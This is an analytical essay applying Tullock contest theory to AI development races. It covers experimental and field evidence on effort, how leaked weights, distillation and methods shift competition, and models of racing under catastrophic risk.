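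A fixed pleasure in winning works like a bigger prize, so it should raise spending by the same percentage in groups of every size. But Lim and colleagues found that spending exceeded the prediction by 32% in pairs, 60% in groups of four and 230% in groups of nine. To explain this, the pleasure of winning would have to be worth about a third of the prize in pairs and more than twice the prize in groups of nine. That sevenfold difference is hard to believe, even if people enjoy beating eight opponents more than beating one.

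Mistakes explain this pattern better. Someone who picks an amount at random spends half of their money on average, no matter how many rivals they have. If some people in a group are confused, or people are confused some of the time, spending per person will therefore fall too little as the group grows. Lim and colleagues fitted models in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. These models matched the spread of spending well, although the fit required noisier choices in groups of nine than in pairs.

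If mistakes affect spending, people should spend more when they have larger endowments. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium is to spend 22.5 each. People with an endowment of 60 spent an average of 29.3, and people with 40 spent 21.0. Choosing at random would give averages of 30 and 20. The smaller endowment reduced total spending from 98% of the prize to 70%, even though 40 is well above the equilibrium amount and so should not constrain spending in theory.

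This may also explain why a few experiments find no overbidding. In one by Schmidt and colleagues, which Morgan and colleagues include in their table, people had an endowment of 80 to spend on a prize of 288. They spent about 38 on average, well below the equilibrium amount of 54 but close to half their endowment. An average near half does not prove that people chose at random. Sheremeta also points out that a bigger endowment makes people richer, which might change how much they want to spend. Chowdhury and Marini find that overbidding rises with the endowment until the endowment is about 1.4 times the prize, and then falls.

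Risk aversion seems to reduce spending, as theory suggests it should for most people. When Millner and Pratt sorted people by their attitudes to risk, the more risk-averse pairs spent 101.5% of the equilibrium amount in the last five rounds and the others spent 122.5%, according to the same table by Morgan and colleagues.

These findings make the Tullock paradox harder to explain. People in laboratories spend more than the equilibrium amount on small prizes, while lobbyists seem to spend far less than the equilibrium amount on large ones. Experience may account for some of the difference, but it only brings spending down towards the equilibrium.

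### Sport and innovation contests

Field data come from experienced people with more at stake, but they usually record performance instead of effort, and often only for individuals. Individual data are a poor guide to total effort. For example, when a raffle grows from five equal contestants to ten, each contestant's predicted effort falls by 44%, even though total effort rises.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied how the number of competitors affects effort on online innovation platforms. Brox and Goller (2024) point out in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* that the study did not account for differences in ability. If the extra entrants in larger contests are weaker, average performance can fall even when nobody tries less hard. Generous prizes may also attract more entrants and make each of them work harder, which would hide any discouragement from the added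 competition. Measuring total effort would require knowing how much work each entrant did, including those who never submitted anything.

List, van Soest and colleagues show in theory, in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, that each contestant's effort can rise rather than fall with the number of contestants if good luck is common enough. Brox and Goller cite Gross's (2020) study of online logo competitions, in which some competition made designers more creative but very intense competition made them less so.

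Other studies measure how competitors perform when a superstar is present. Drugov and Ryvkin list negative effects in golf and chess and positive ones in sprinting, track and field, and swimming. Only the negative effects fit the discouragement effect. Neither result shows what happens to total effort, since these studies measure only the superstar's rivals. A superstar who discourages everyone else can still raise total effective effort, as Carol did when she joined Alan and Bob with 25-cent tickets.

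Darts data are unusually clean because players throw separately and their scores are easy to compare. Brox and Goller analysed 4,776 professional matches from 2010 to 2020, using the random draw of opponents to separate the effect of an ability gap from that of the abilities themselves. As the gap widened, the weaker player performed worse and the stronger player performed moderately better, whereas the raffle form of the Tullock contest predicts that both would exert less effort.

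The stronger players were not necessarily trying harder against weak opponents. Brox and Goller suggest that they may choke under pressure in close matches, or may especially dread losing to someone much worse. Either way, a narrower gap could lower their scores without making them lazier. Since the two players' scores moved in opposite directions, whether the combined effect is positive or negative depends on how much weight each score gets.

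Some results from darts look like responses to incentives. Each match gives one player a built-in head start. Weaker players did better when they had it, and their stronger opponents did no worse. Stronger players performed worse when their likely next opponent was stronger, perhaps because winning the current match was then worth less.

### People in an AI race game

Unlike these contests, the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had people choose between speed and safety. Participants played in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize,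 but could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

The data supported neither of the two main preregistered predictions. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The results about falling behind come from later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants.

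In the fullest version of that analysis, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third if both players had just chosen Safe (p = 0.048). When the model omitted the player's first-round choice, the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). It also changed sign for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

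The opponent's last move was a better predictor. If it was Unsafe, the odds of an Unsafe reply were about 1.8 times as high. This could reflect fear or spite, but it could also be sensible play. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give the payoffs for the same game, with a prize of 100. If both players make the same choice in every round, without regard to the other, the average payoffs are:

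| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. When it is 60% or 90%, a player does better by matching the other, so copying an opponent's last move is reasonable. Both players do far better if both play Safe, but a player who expects the other to play Unsafe has no reason to play Safe.

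The experiment cannot show whether more competition makes people less safe, because every participant faced exactly one rival. It also differs greatly from a real AI race. Developers can raise money, hire safety researchers, change direction or drop out, while participants could only choose between two speeds. In the game, only a winner who took the risk can suffer a setback, and it harms nobody else. Real developers could harm their rivals and everyone else, as models of catastrophe risk assume.

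### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game and versions with three, four and five players. Some models chose Unsafe about equally often overall but responded differently to risk, to their opponents' moves and to being ahead or behind. In the larger races, Unsafe choices did not become steadily more or less common as the number of players grew, and the pattern differed between models.

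Some of these choices may have reflected confusion. Models that could recall the rules often struggled to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing the labels for their answers could change their choices, even though the game was the same. Pham and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the models, prompts and settings they tested, and warn that the game does not fully represent a real AI company.

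Adding players to this game also lowers each player's payoff, because they share a fixed benefit of 4 per round. A Safe player also pays a cost of 1 per round. If everyone is Safe, each earns 1 per round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 in a five-player race. If everyone is Unsafe, the payoff falls from 2 to 0.8. A model that behaves differently with five players might therefore be reacting to the lower payoffs rather than the extra competition.

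The game also cannot test whether a third rival raises total effort, because its rules guarantee that a third player never reduces total progress in a round, whatever the players decide. Two players together advance at most three steps per round, even if both are Unsafe, and three players together advance at least three, even if all are Safe.

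## Translating a leak of AI technology into contest terms

A contest model contains a prize, a set of contestants and a unit cost for each, so a leak of AI technology can change the predicted effort only by changing one of these. It may add another viable rival, lower the unit cost of a laggard that was already competing, reduce the leader's advantage or make winning less valuable. The first three usually raise effective effort, and the last lowers it.

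Which of these happens depends much more on what the leak transfers than on how the laggard got it. A training method is equally useful whether a spy stole it, a new employee remembered it or a researcher revealed it at a conference.

| What leaks | What the recipient gains | What changes in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model's weights | A present capability and a research tool | Winning may be worth less, and the laggard's unit cost may fall |
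| Outputs used to train a copy | Cheap training data | The laggard's unit cost falls while it is catching up |
| Research methods | Knowledge of how to build the next model | The laggard's unit cost falls for later models too, so the leader's advantage shrinks |

None of these leaks adds a viable rival directly. That happens only if a laggard's unit cost falls below the cutoff for competing.

### A finished model

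A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A laggard that steals the best model's weights immediately catches up with the leader's current capabilities. But the leader still has the chips, staff and data it will use to build the next model.

Stolen weights can therefore work more like free raffle tickets than cheap ones. Suppose that Alan and Bob are each about to buy 25 tickets at $1 for a $100 prize when someone gives Bob 10. The value of another ticket to Bob depends on how many he and Alan hold, not on how he got them, so he still stops at 25 and buys only 15. Alan has no reason to change his plans, and total spending falls from $50 to $40.

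Suppose the 10 free tickets go to Carol instead. She would have to pay $2.50 a ticket and was staying out. With the free tickets, she has a 17% chance of winning without buying any, and Alan and Bob each cut their spending slightly, to $24.27. In both cases the gift reduces new effort, whereas a low enough ticket price for Bob or Carol would have increased it.

This comparison works only if the stolen model counts towards winning. It does if the prize goes to whoever first reaches some level of capability, because the laggard can then skip some of the work needed to get there. It counts for much less if every developer has to train its next model from scratch. Even then, the stolen model lowers the laggard's unit cost, because the laggard's engineers can use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data, and the leader cannot cut off their access.

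### Copied outputs

A laggard can also train its own model on a better model's answers (distillation). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of taking billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models for this purpose. The agencies conclude that this made development much faster and training cheaper. In the contest, that is a lower unit cost, but their summary does not quantify either saving.

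Moonshot denies that copying explains its success. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) reports that Moonshot attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model mainly to original changes to the architecture. 佘 adds that the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved again after American developers had strengthened their defences against copying. I think this is weak evidence, since the defences may not have worked well and Moonshot could have kept using any data it already had.

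Both sides could be partly right if copying helps mainly with the early stages of training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes copied outputs as mostly a starting point, with the larger gains coming later from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Its author, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, suspects that Chinese developers copy from models because it is much cheaper than paying human experts, whom they could also hire in China. If so, blocking distillation would raise their costs without stopping them.

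The savings also vary between skills. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that copying can greatly improve a particular skill, especially for a developer that doesn't yet have a full training process for it.

Suppose copying halves the cost of stages that make up 30% of a laggard's budget. The laggard's unit cost then falls by 15%. Against four equal leaders with a unit cost of $1, a laggard needs a unit cost below $1.33 to compete. A laggard that starts at $1.50 drops to about $1.28 and can compete. One that starts at $1.60 drops to $1.36 and still stays out.

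A rival can benefit from a model without copying it. The NSA, CISA and FBI also report that MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code to write and improve its own software. Stealing weights adds less to a laggard's research when the laggard can already use the leader's model this way, and more when the leader has kept its best model private.

### Research methods

A leaked method can lower the cost of every later model until the leader finds something better. The saving could be large because AI developers use much of their research computing to find out what works. Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs used a minority of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer that can learn from the leading developers should in theory need fewer experiments.

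For example, suppose experiments use three quarters of a laggard's computing budget. A leak that makes half of them unnecessary would cut its computing costs by 37.5%. But MiniMax and Z.ai, smaller companies that could already learn from the frontier, also used only a minority of their computing for final runs. This suggests that following others has not spared them most of the work outside final runs.

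To change the odds, a method also has to help the laggard more than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes this point about all the ways developers with little computing power can catch up. An equal saving for all developers speeds up progress but doesn't change the odds, just as cheaper tickets for everyone wouldn't change the odds in a lottery. The same work lists three routes for the laggards: finding better algorithms and data faster than the leaders, replicating the leaders' innovations, and using the leaders' models. Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking, though catching up by the others could make it easier to overtake later.

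The Soviet atomic bomb is a well-documented case of leaked methods. Two spies gave the Soviet Union the American design for a plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test in 1949. The design was especially useful because the Western allies had bought up most of the high-quality uranium ore. The Soviets' poorer ore would have made a simpler uranium bomb slower and more expensive to build, but it was good enough to produce plutonium. A leaked method that let developers train good models on fewer or weaker chips could undermine controls on AI chips in the same way.

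The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviets two to three years. The historian Michael Gordin thinks it may have saved them no time, because they checked what they had stolen so carefully, although it did make them more certain of success. An AI developer that stole a method would also have to test it, and would lack the leader's experience in judging which experiments are worth running. That experience is hard to steal because it is hard to write down.

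### How far behind the laggards are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of how close the followers are. Publishing weights makes the followers' progress easy to compare with the leaders', though deliberate publication is not a leak. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Using a different index, Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

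The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, scoring 160 against the leaders' 171, though some scores rest on only a few tests. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

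We cannot infer unit costs from these lags. A developer that is three months behind might make as much progress per dollar as the leader but spend less in total. It might even pay less for the same progress, because following is often cheaper than going first, and still be unable to overtake. In a race to be first, the relevant cost is that of new progress at the frontier.

A lag can also change while everyone's costs stay the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. By December 3, the same model was 93 days behind because 29 more days had passed.

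We also can't infer from the lag how long catching up will take. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the time since the leader was at the laggard's current level from the time the laggard will need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader gains two points a month on some test, the laggard gains one, and the laggard is six points behind. The leader passed the laggard's current level three months ago, but the laggard needs six months to reach the leader's current level. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

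Estimating a laggard's unit cost properly would require knowing how much it and the leader each spent over the same period and how much progress each made. Separating out copied progress would be even harder.

### Whether the recipient can compete

Chips are probably the most important thing that a leak does not transfer. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

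This compares single sites, so it is a poor measure of how much computing power a company or country can use. A developer may have several data centres, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the shortage extends beyond one site. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

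A shortage of chips can raise a laggard's unit cost if it has to pay more than the leaders for the same computing power. It can also limit the laggard's spending, like that of the contestants with small budgets, if no more chips are available at a reasonable price. A leaked method helps with high costs and makes each chip more productive, but the laggard may still have too few chips to spend as much as it would like.

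Theory gives another reason to expect few viable rivals. Naudé and Dimitri (2019), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, model a winner-takes-all race for AI with abilities as general as a person's. Only the most competitive teams enter, because every team that enters must pay for research and only one wins. They conclude that the number of teams is unlikely ever to be very large, because such an AI is so hard to build. Their race is an all-pay contest rather than a raffle, but the raffle's cutoff also keeps weaker teams out.

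Leaks can be harmful even when there are few teams, because a leak of methods may make another team competitive, and one more viable rival changes total effort more when the field is small. Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AI and using public procurement, partly to raise the amount of research needed to compete, and leaked methods would lower that amount.

They also find that a prize for reaching an intermediate stage makes it more likely that someone will reach the final one. Stolen weights may reduce this intermediate prize, since a developer earns less from its current model if others can run the same one. A theft could therefore weaken the incentive to race even if the thief never gets close to the final prize.

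### When winners expect to be copied

Contestants compete for the difference between what the winner gets and what a loser gets. If the winner gets $100 and the losers get nothing, the prize is $100. Suppose that copying costs the winner $3 in lost sales and gives each loser $3 in benefits. Winning is then worth $97 and losing is worth $3, so the prize that affects each contestant's effort is $94.

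Even a small fall in the prize can cancel the effect of another rival. With r = 1, going from four equal rivals to five raises total effort by 6.7%, from 75% to 80% of the prize. If the prize falls by 6.25%, to $93.75, five rivals spend $75, the same as four did for $100. In general, one more equal rival leaves total effort unchanged if the prize falls by 1/n², where n is the original number:

| Equal rivals before | Rise in total effort from one more | Fall in the prize that cancels it |
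|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If a winner would earn the same amount every month for 16 months before others caught up, being copied one month earlier would reduce its prize by 6.25%.

A theft that no one expected can strengthen a laggard immediately, while the leaders keep competing for what they believe is the full prize. The leaders cut back only once they expect the next winner to lose its technology too. A single leak may therefore raise effort at first and lower it later.

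Some of the prize is also hard to copy. A winner may keep its customers, its chips and whatever it gained from its lead before the theft. If a few weeks' lead is enough to gain a lasting military or commercial advantage, later copying hardly affects the value of winning.

By the same reasoning, protecting model weights better could make the race more intense. If nobody can steal the winner's model, the winner keeps its advantage longer and the losers go without one longer, and both give developers more reason to spend. This side effect is plausible, but it doesn't show that security does more harm than good, because security also keeps technology away from rivals that might become viable.

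The nuclear case suggests, however, that spying leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. A developer a year ahead of its rivals can spend a few months checking its model and still win, but it may feel it can't if they have just copied its work. Spying can also make rivals more hostile and less willing to cooperate. The discovery of the atomic spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have made countries less likely to agree to international control of nuclear weapons.

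This reply can be right even if the prospect of copying lowers total effort, because it is about how carefully developers work and not how much they spend. But it assumes that the leader knows it is ahead. Complete secrecy would leave developers guessing about their rivals' progress, so a leader might rush anyway. A developer could instead keep its methods secret but let others see roughly how capable its models are.

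Copying might also let several developers each gain the full value of success instead of dividing it. In Leppälä's model, similarly, each lobbyist who performs close enough to the best wins their own favour. If each contestant has a chance p of winning in equilibrium and r = 1, each spends p(1 − p) times the prize. With five contestants and $100 prizes, total effort is $80 if one contestant wins on average, peaks at $125 with an average of 2.5 winners, and falls back to $80 with four. Having more winners can therefore raise total effort, as long as losing remains a real possibility.

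But in Leppälä's model everyone has to perform well to win. That might fit a market in which several developers can sell excellent models if they stay near the frontier, but not a laggard that only waits to steal the winner's model, since its reward does not depend on its effort.

### One leak from start to finish

Suppose that four leading developers compete for a $100 prize, and each pays $1 per unit of progress towards the next generation of models. A fifth developer would have to pay $1.60 per unit, which is above the $1.33 cutoff for entering, so it stays out. It then steals a leader's weights, and its engineers work faster with the stolen model, which lowers its unit cost to $1.40. That is still above the cutoff, so it still stays out.

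Next it learns some of the leaders' training methods, and its unit cost falls to $1.20. There are now five active contestants. If it then learns the rest, its unit cost falls to $1, which is levelling and not entry. The table shows what happens with the full prize, and with a prize of $95 because everyone expects the winner's work to leak:

| Fifth developer's unit cost | Its chance of winning | Total spending, $100 prize | Effective effort, $100 prize | Total spending, $95 prize | Effective effort, $95 prize |
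|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 (no leak) | 0% | $75.00 | 75.0 | $71.25 | 71.3 |
| $1.40 (weights) | 0% | $75.00 | 75.0 | $71.25 | 71.3 |
| $1.20 (some methods) | 7.7% | $78.11 | 76.9 | $74.20 | 73.1 |
| $1.00 (all methods) | 20% | $80.00 | 80.0 | $76.00 | 76.0 |

With the full prize, stealing weights changes nothing here, adding a rival raises effective effort by 2.6%, and levelling raises it by another 4%. With the smaller prize, both totals fall below the original 75 unless the laggard closes most of the gap.

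A laggard with a unit cost of $1.20 is also barely viable. It expects a profit of only 59 cents, so any larger fixed cost, such as that of setting up a data centre, would keep it out. With a unit cost of $1, it would expect a profit of $4.

Only the leaders might expect to be copied, perhaps because nobody thinks a laggard's work is worth stealing. Suppose winning is worth $95 to each leader and $100 to a laggard with a unit cost of $1.20. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 7.7% to 11.3% because winning is worth less to the leaders. Total spending is then $75.60, slightly more than before the leak, but effective effort is 73.9, slightly less.

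All these cases assume that the laggard can buy as many chips as it wants. Suppose instead that it has learned everything and pays $1 per unit, but has only enough chips to spend $1.32, about a fourteenth of what each leader spends. With a $100 prize, total effort rises only from $75 to $75.44, and a 0.6% fall in the prize would cancel the increase. With a $95 prize, the total is $71.69.

In this example, perfect security would restore the original four-way race for the full prize, with a total effort of $75. That is $1 less than in a race for $95 with an equal fifth developer that has plenty of chips, and $3.31 more than in the same race when the fifth developer has few chips. Security is therefore more likely to increase racing when potential thieves lack the means to build on the technology.

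## Judging the harm when racing raises the risk of catastrophe

The dissipation ratio compares what contestants spend with the value of the prize, and it leaves out the effects on everyone else. If four drug companies together spend $75 million racing for a $100 million patent, they dissipate 75% of its value, but patients may gain far more than that from the drug. If four developers spend the same amount racing to build a technology that could kill people, and the prize is also worth $100 million, the ratio is again 75%. It treats this spending as waste in both cases, although the first race does good and the second may do terrible harm.

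The ratio can even fall as the danger rises. If each raffle ticket were a step towards a dangerous technology, Carol's 25-cent tickets would speed up progress while reducing total spending.

### A raffle that endangers its players

One extra assumption turns the raffle into a dangerous race. (The example below extends the raffle formula and does not come from a published model.) Suppose that the prize is $100 and a unit of effort costs $1. Each unit that anyone produces also makes a shared catastrophe slightly more likely, which costs every contestant 25 cents on average. A contestant then acts as if effort cost $1.25 a unit, so total effort is 80% of what it would be in the ordinary raffle:

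| Contestants | Total effort | Their combined expected loss | Effort plus loss | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40.00 | $20.00 | $60.00 | $20.00 |
| 3 | $53.33 | $40.00 | $93.33 | $2.22 |
| 4 | $60.00 | $60.00 | $120.00 | −$5.00 |

With four contestants, effort and losses together add up to more than the prize. This cannot happen in an ordinary contest, where quitting is free, but here a contestant who quits still bears the risk that the others create. If one of the four quits and the other three go on spending $15 each, the quitter loses $11.25 on average, compared with $5 for staying in. If all four agreed to spend only $1 each, each would expect a profit of $23.

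The loss column overstates the harm from entry, because the fourth contestant already expected to lose $13.33 as a bystander. The four parties' combined expected losses rise from $53.33 to $60 when it enters, a 12.5% increase that matches the rise in total effort. The expected losses of people outside the contest also rise by 12.5%, and the contestants have no reason to consider those losses.

The danger also makes the dissipation ratio look better. Four contestants use up 75% of the prize in the ordinary raffle but only 60% here, because they hold back out of fear for themselves. Their restraint makes it easier for weaker rivals to compete. In the earlier leak example, the laggard that stole a leader's weights stayed out because its unit cost of $1.40 was above the $1.33 cutoff. With a shared loss of 25 cents per unit, the leaders produce less and the cutoff rises to about $1.42. The laggard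 now competes, though its chance of winning is below 1%.

Contestants hold back here because their own effort adds to the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, in which racers lose even this restraint. The catastrophe hurts every racer no matter who gets there first, so it cancels out when a racer compares leading with following. Each may then race even if the race has negative value once the risk is included.

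### Cutting corners to get ahead

In the raffle, every unit of effort is equally dangerous. Real developers can also choose how carefully to work, and this may matter more than how much they spend. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models only this choice. Each team has a fixed capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The model does not include spending, so the danger can change while total spending stays the same.

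A large µ means skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing to a successful rival. It runs from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams have safety level s, a team that cuts its own by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

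s = µ / (en)

or teams take full precautions if this is more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so each takes less care. If µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four.

Teams may instead know their own capability but not their rivals'. The able ones then feel safe enough to take full precautions, and only the weak ones gamble. If every team knows every capability, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second team, and its safety level is its lead divided by e. For an enmity of 0.5, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

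| Teams | Each knows only its own capability, skill matters little (µ = 1) | Each knows only its own capability, skill matters a lot (µ = 5) | All capabilities are public, skill matters a lot (µ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 63% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 72% | 1.3% | 21.9% |
| 10 | 83% | 17.4% | 37.6% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but in the middle column, going from two teams to five more than halves the risk. Armstrong and colleagues explain that with more teams, the winner is less likely to be one of the weak ones that take risks. This exception does not last as more teams join, because a team takes full precautions only if its capability is at least e(n − 1) + 1, which is 1.5 with two teams and 5.5 with ten. When µ is 5, no team can reach 5.5, so with ten teams none takes full precautions.

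In this model, a leak can raise the risk of disaster without adding a competitor. Suppose that capabilities are public, e is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.4. The leader's safety level is then 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If a leak cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader still wins, but its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

This jump is so large partly because the slightest lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also allows for luck, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning about a rival may then lower the danger if the two discover that they are far apart and relax, or raise it if they discover that they are close and cut corners on safety.

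Developers can also move staff and computing power from safety to speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between the two. In the model, if more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. This risk rises even though total spending stays the same, as it did when contestants split a fixed pool of money.

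Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation: a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Nobody quits the dangerous raffle for the same reason.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety changes sign at the critical number of firms. Below that number, more resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. A leak that makes research cheaper for everyone might work similarly, lowering the risk in an industry with few firms and raising it in one with many.

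### How long a lab will wait

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a lab will accept it. The model covers a takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but it can also mean more time with dangerous models.

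The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 0.01 means about a 1% chance, and an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance. The value of a month is how much H falls if every lab slows down enough to arrive a month later.

Suppose that there are N equal labs and one considers arriving a month earlier. It weighs one cost against two gains:

- Each lab is responsible for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so moving alone adds only 1/N of the value of a month to the danger.
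- The lab gets its payoff a month sooner, which is worth r. (In this model r is the monthly discount rate and not decisiveness.)
- The lab is more likely to win the prize. Under the model's logit rule, each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, which raises its chance of winning by about κ(N − 1)/N². As a fraction of everything the lab has at stake, this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the labs' total value.

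In equilibrium the cost equals the gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives

value of a month = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle, because a lab will wait another month only if waiting lowers the cumulative hazard by at least this much. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, no lab's odds of winning would change and the labs would take the whole hazard into account, so the hurdle would be just r.

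In the main scenario there are three labs, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The racing hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The prize makes up most of it. Changing the number of labs gives:

| Labs | Racing hurdle, per month | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
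| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that three racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research, and chose κ so that the model reproduces the example. The row for three labs therefore restates the assumptions, and the other rows show what the model predicts if those assumptions are right. If three racing labs face a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

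The fourth lab in the table also has as much computing power as each of the others. A lagging lab that has only stolen some methods has less, so the rise from 75% to 81% probably overstates the effect of a leak, even within this scenario.

How much of the harm is attributed to the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize's reward for speed first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement that a common rule would bring. But if each lab first had to count all the hazard it creates, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the reward for speed would then account for only 39% of the total improvement. The order matters because the two problems multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates is also more willing to chase the prize.

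### Whether danger adds up

In the table, adding a fourth lab makes every lab race harder, partly because Gan assumes that the industry is equally dangerous at any given speed however many labs it has. A fourth lab therefore reduces the share of the danger that each of the others is responsible for.

Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each lab creates a fixed amount of danger, so a new lab adds to the total. The hurdle is then 7.5% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three labs, each one can therefore put less of its computing power into capability research as others join. With more rivals, a month's head start is less likely to decide who wins, while each lab still has its existing business to lose. Total risk still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which run from one lab to five, because the new lab adds more danger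 than the others remove.

Total effort can fall if the dangers players create do not add up. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and strength determines the chance of winning through a Tullock rule. A catastrophe happens if any player crosses an unknown threshold, so only the loosest restrictions matter for the risk. A player who is stricter than the loosest lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level, and the one who wants the prize most determines how low the risk can be.

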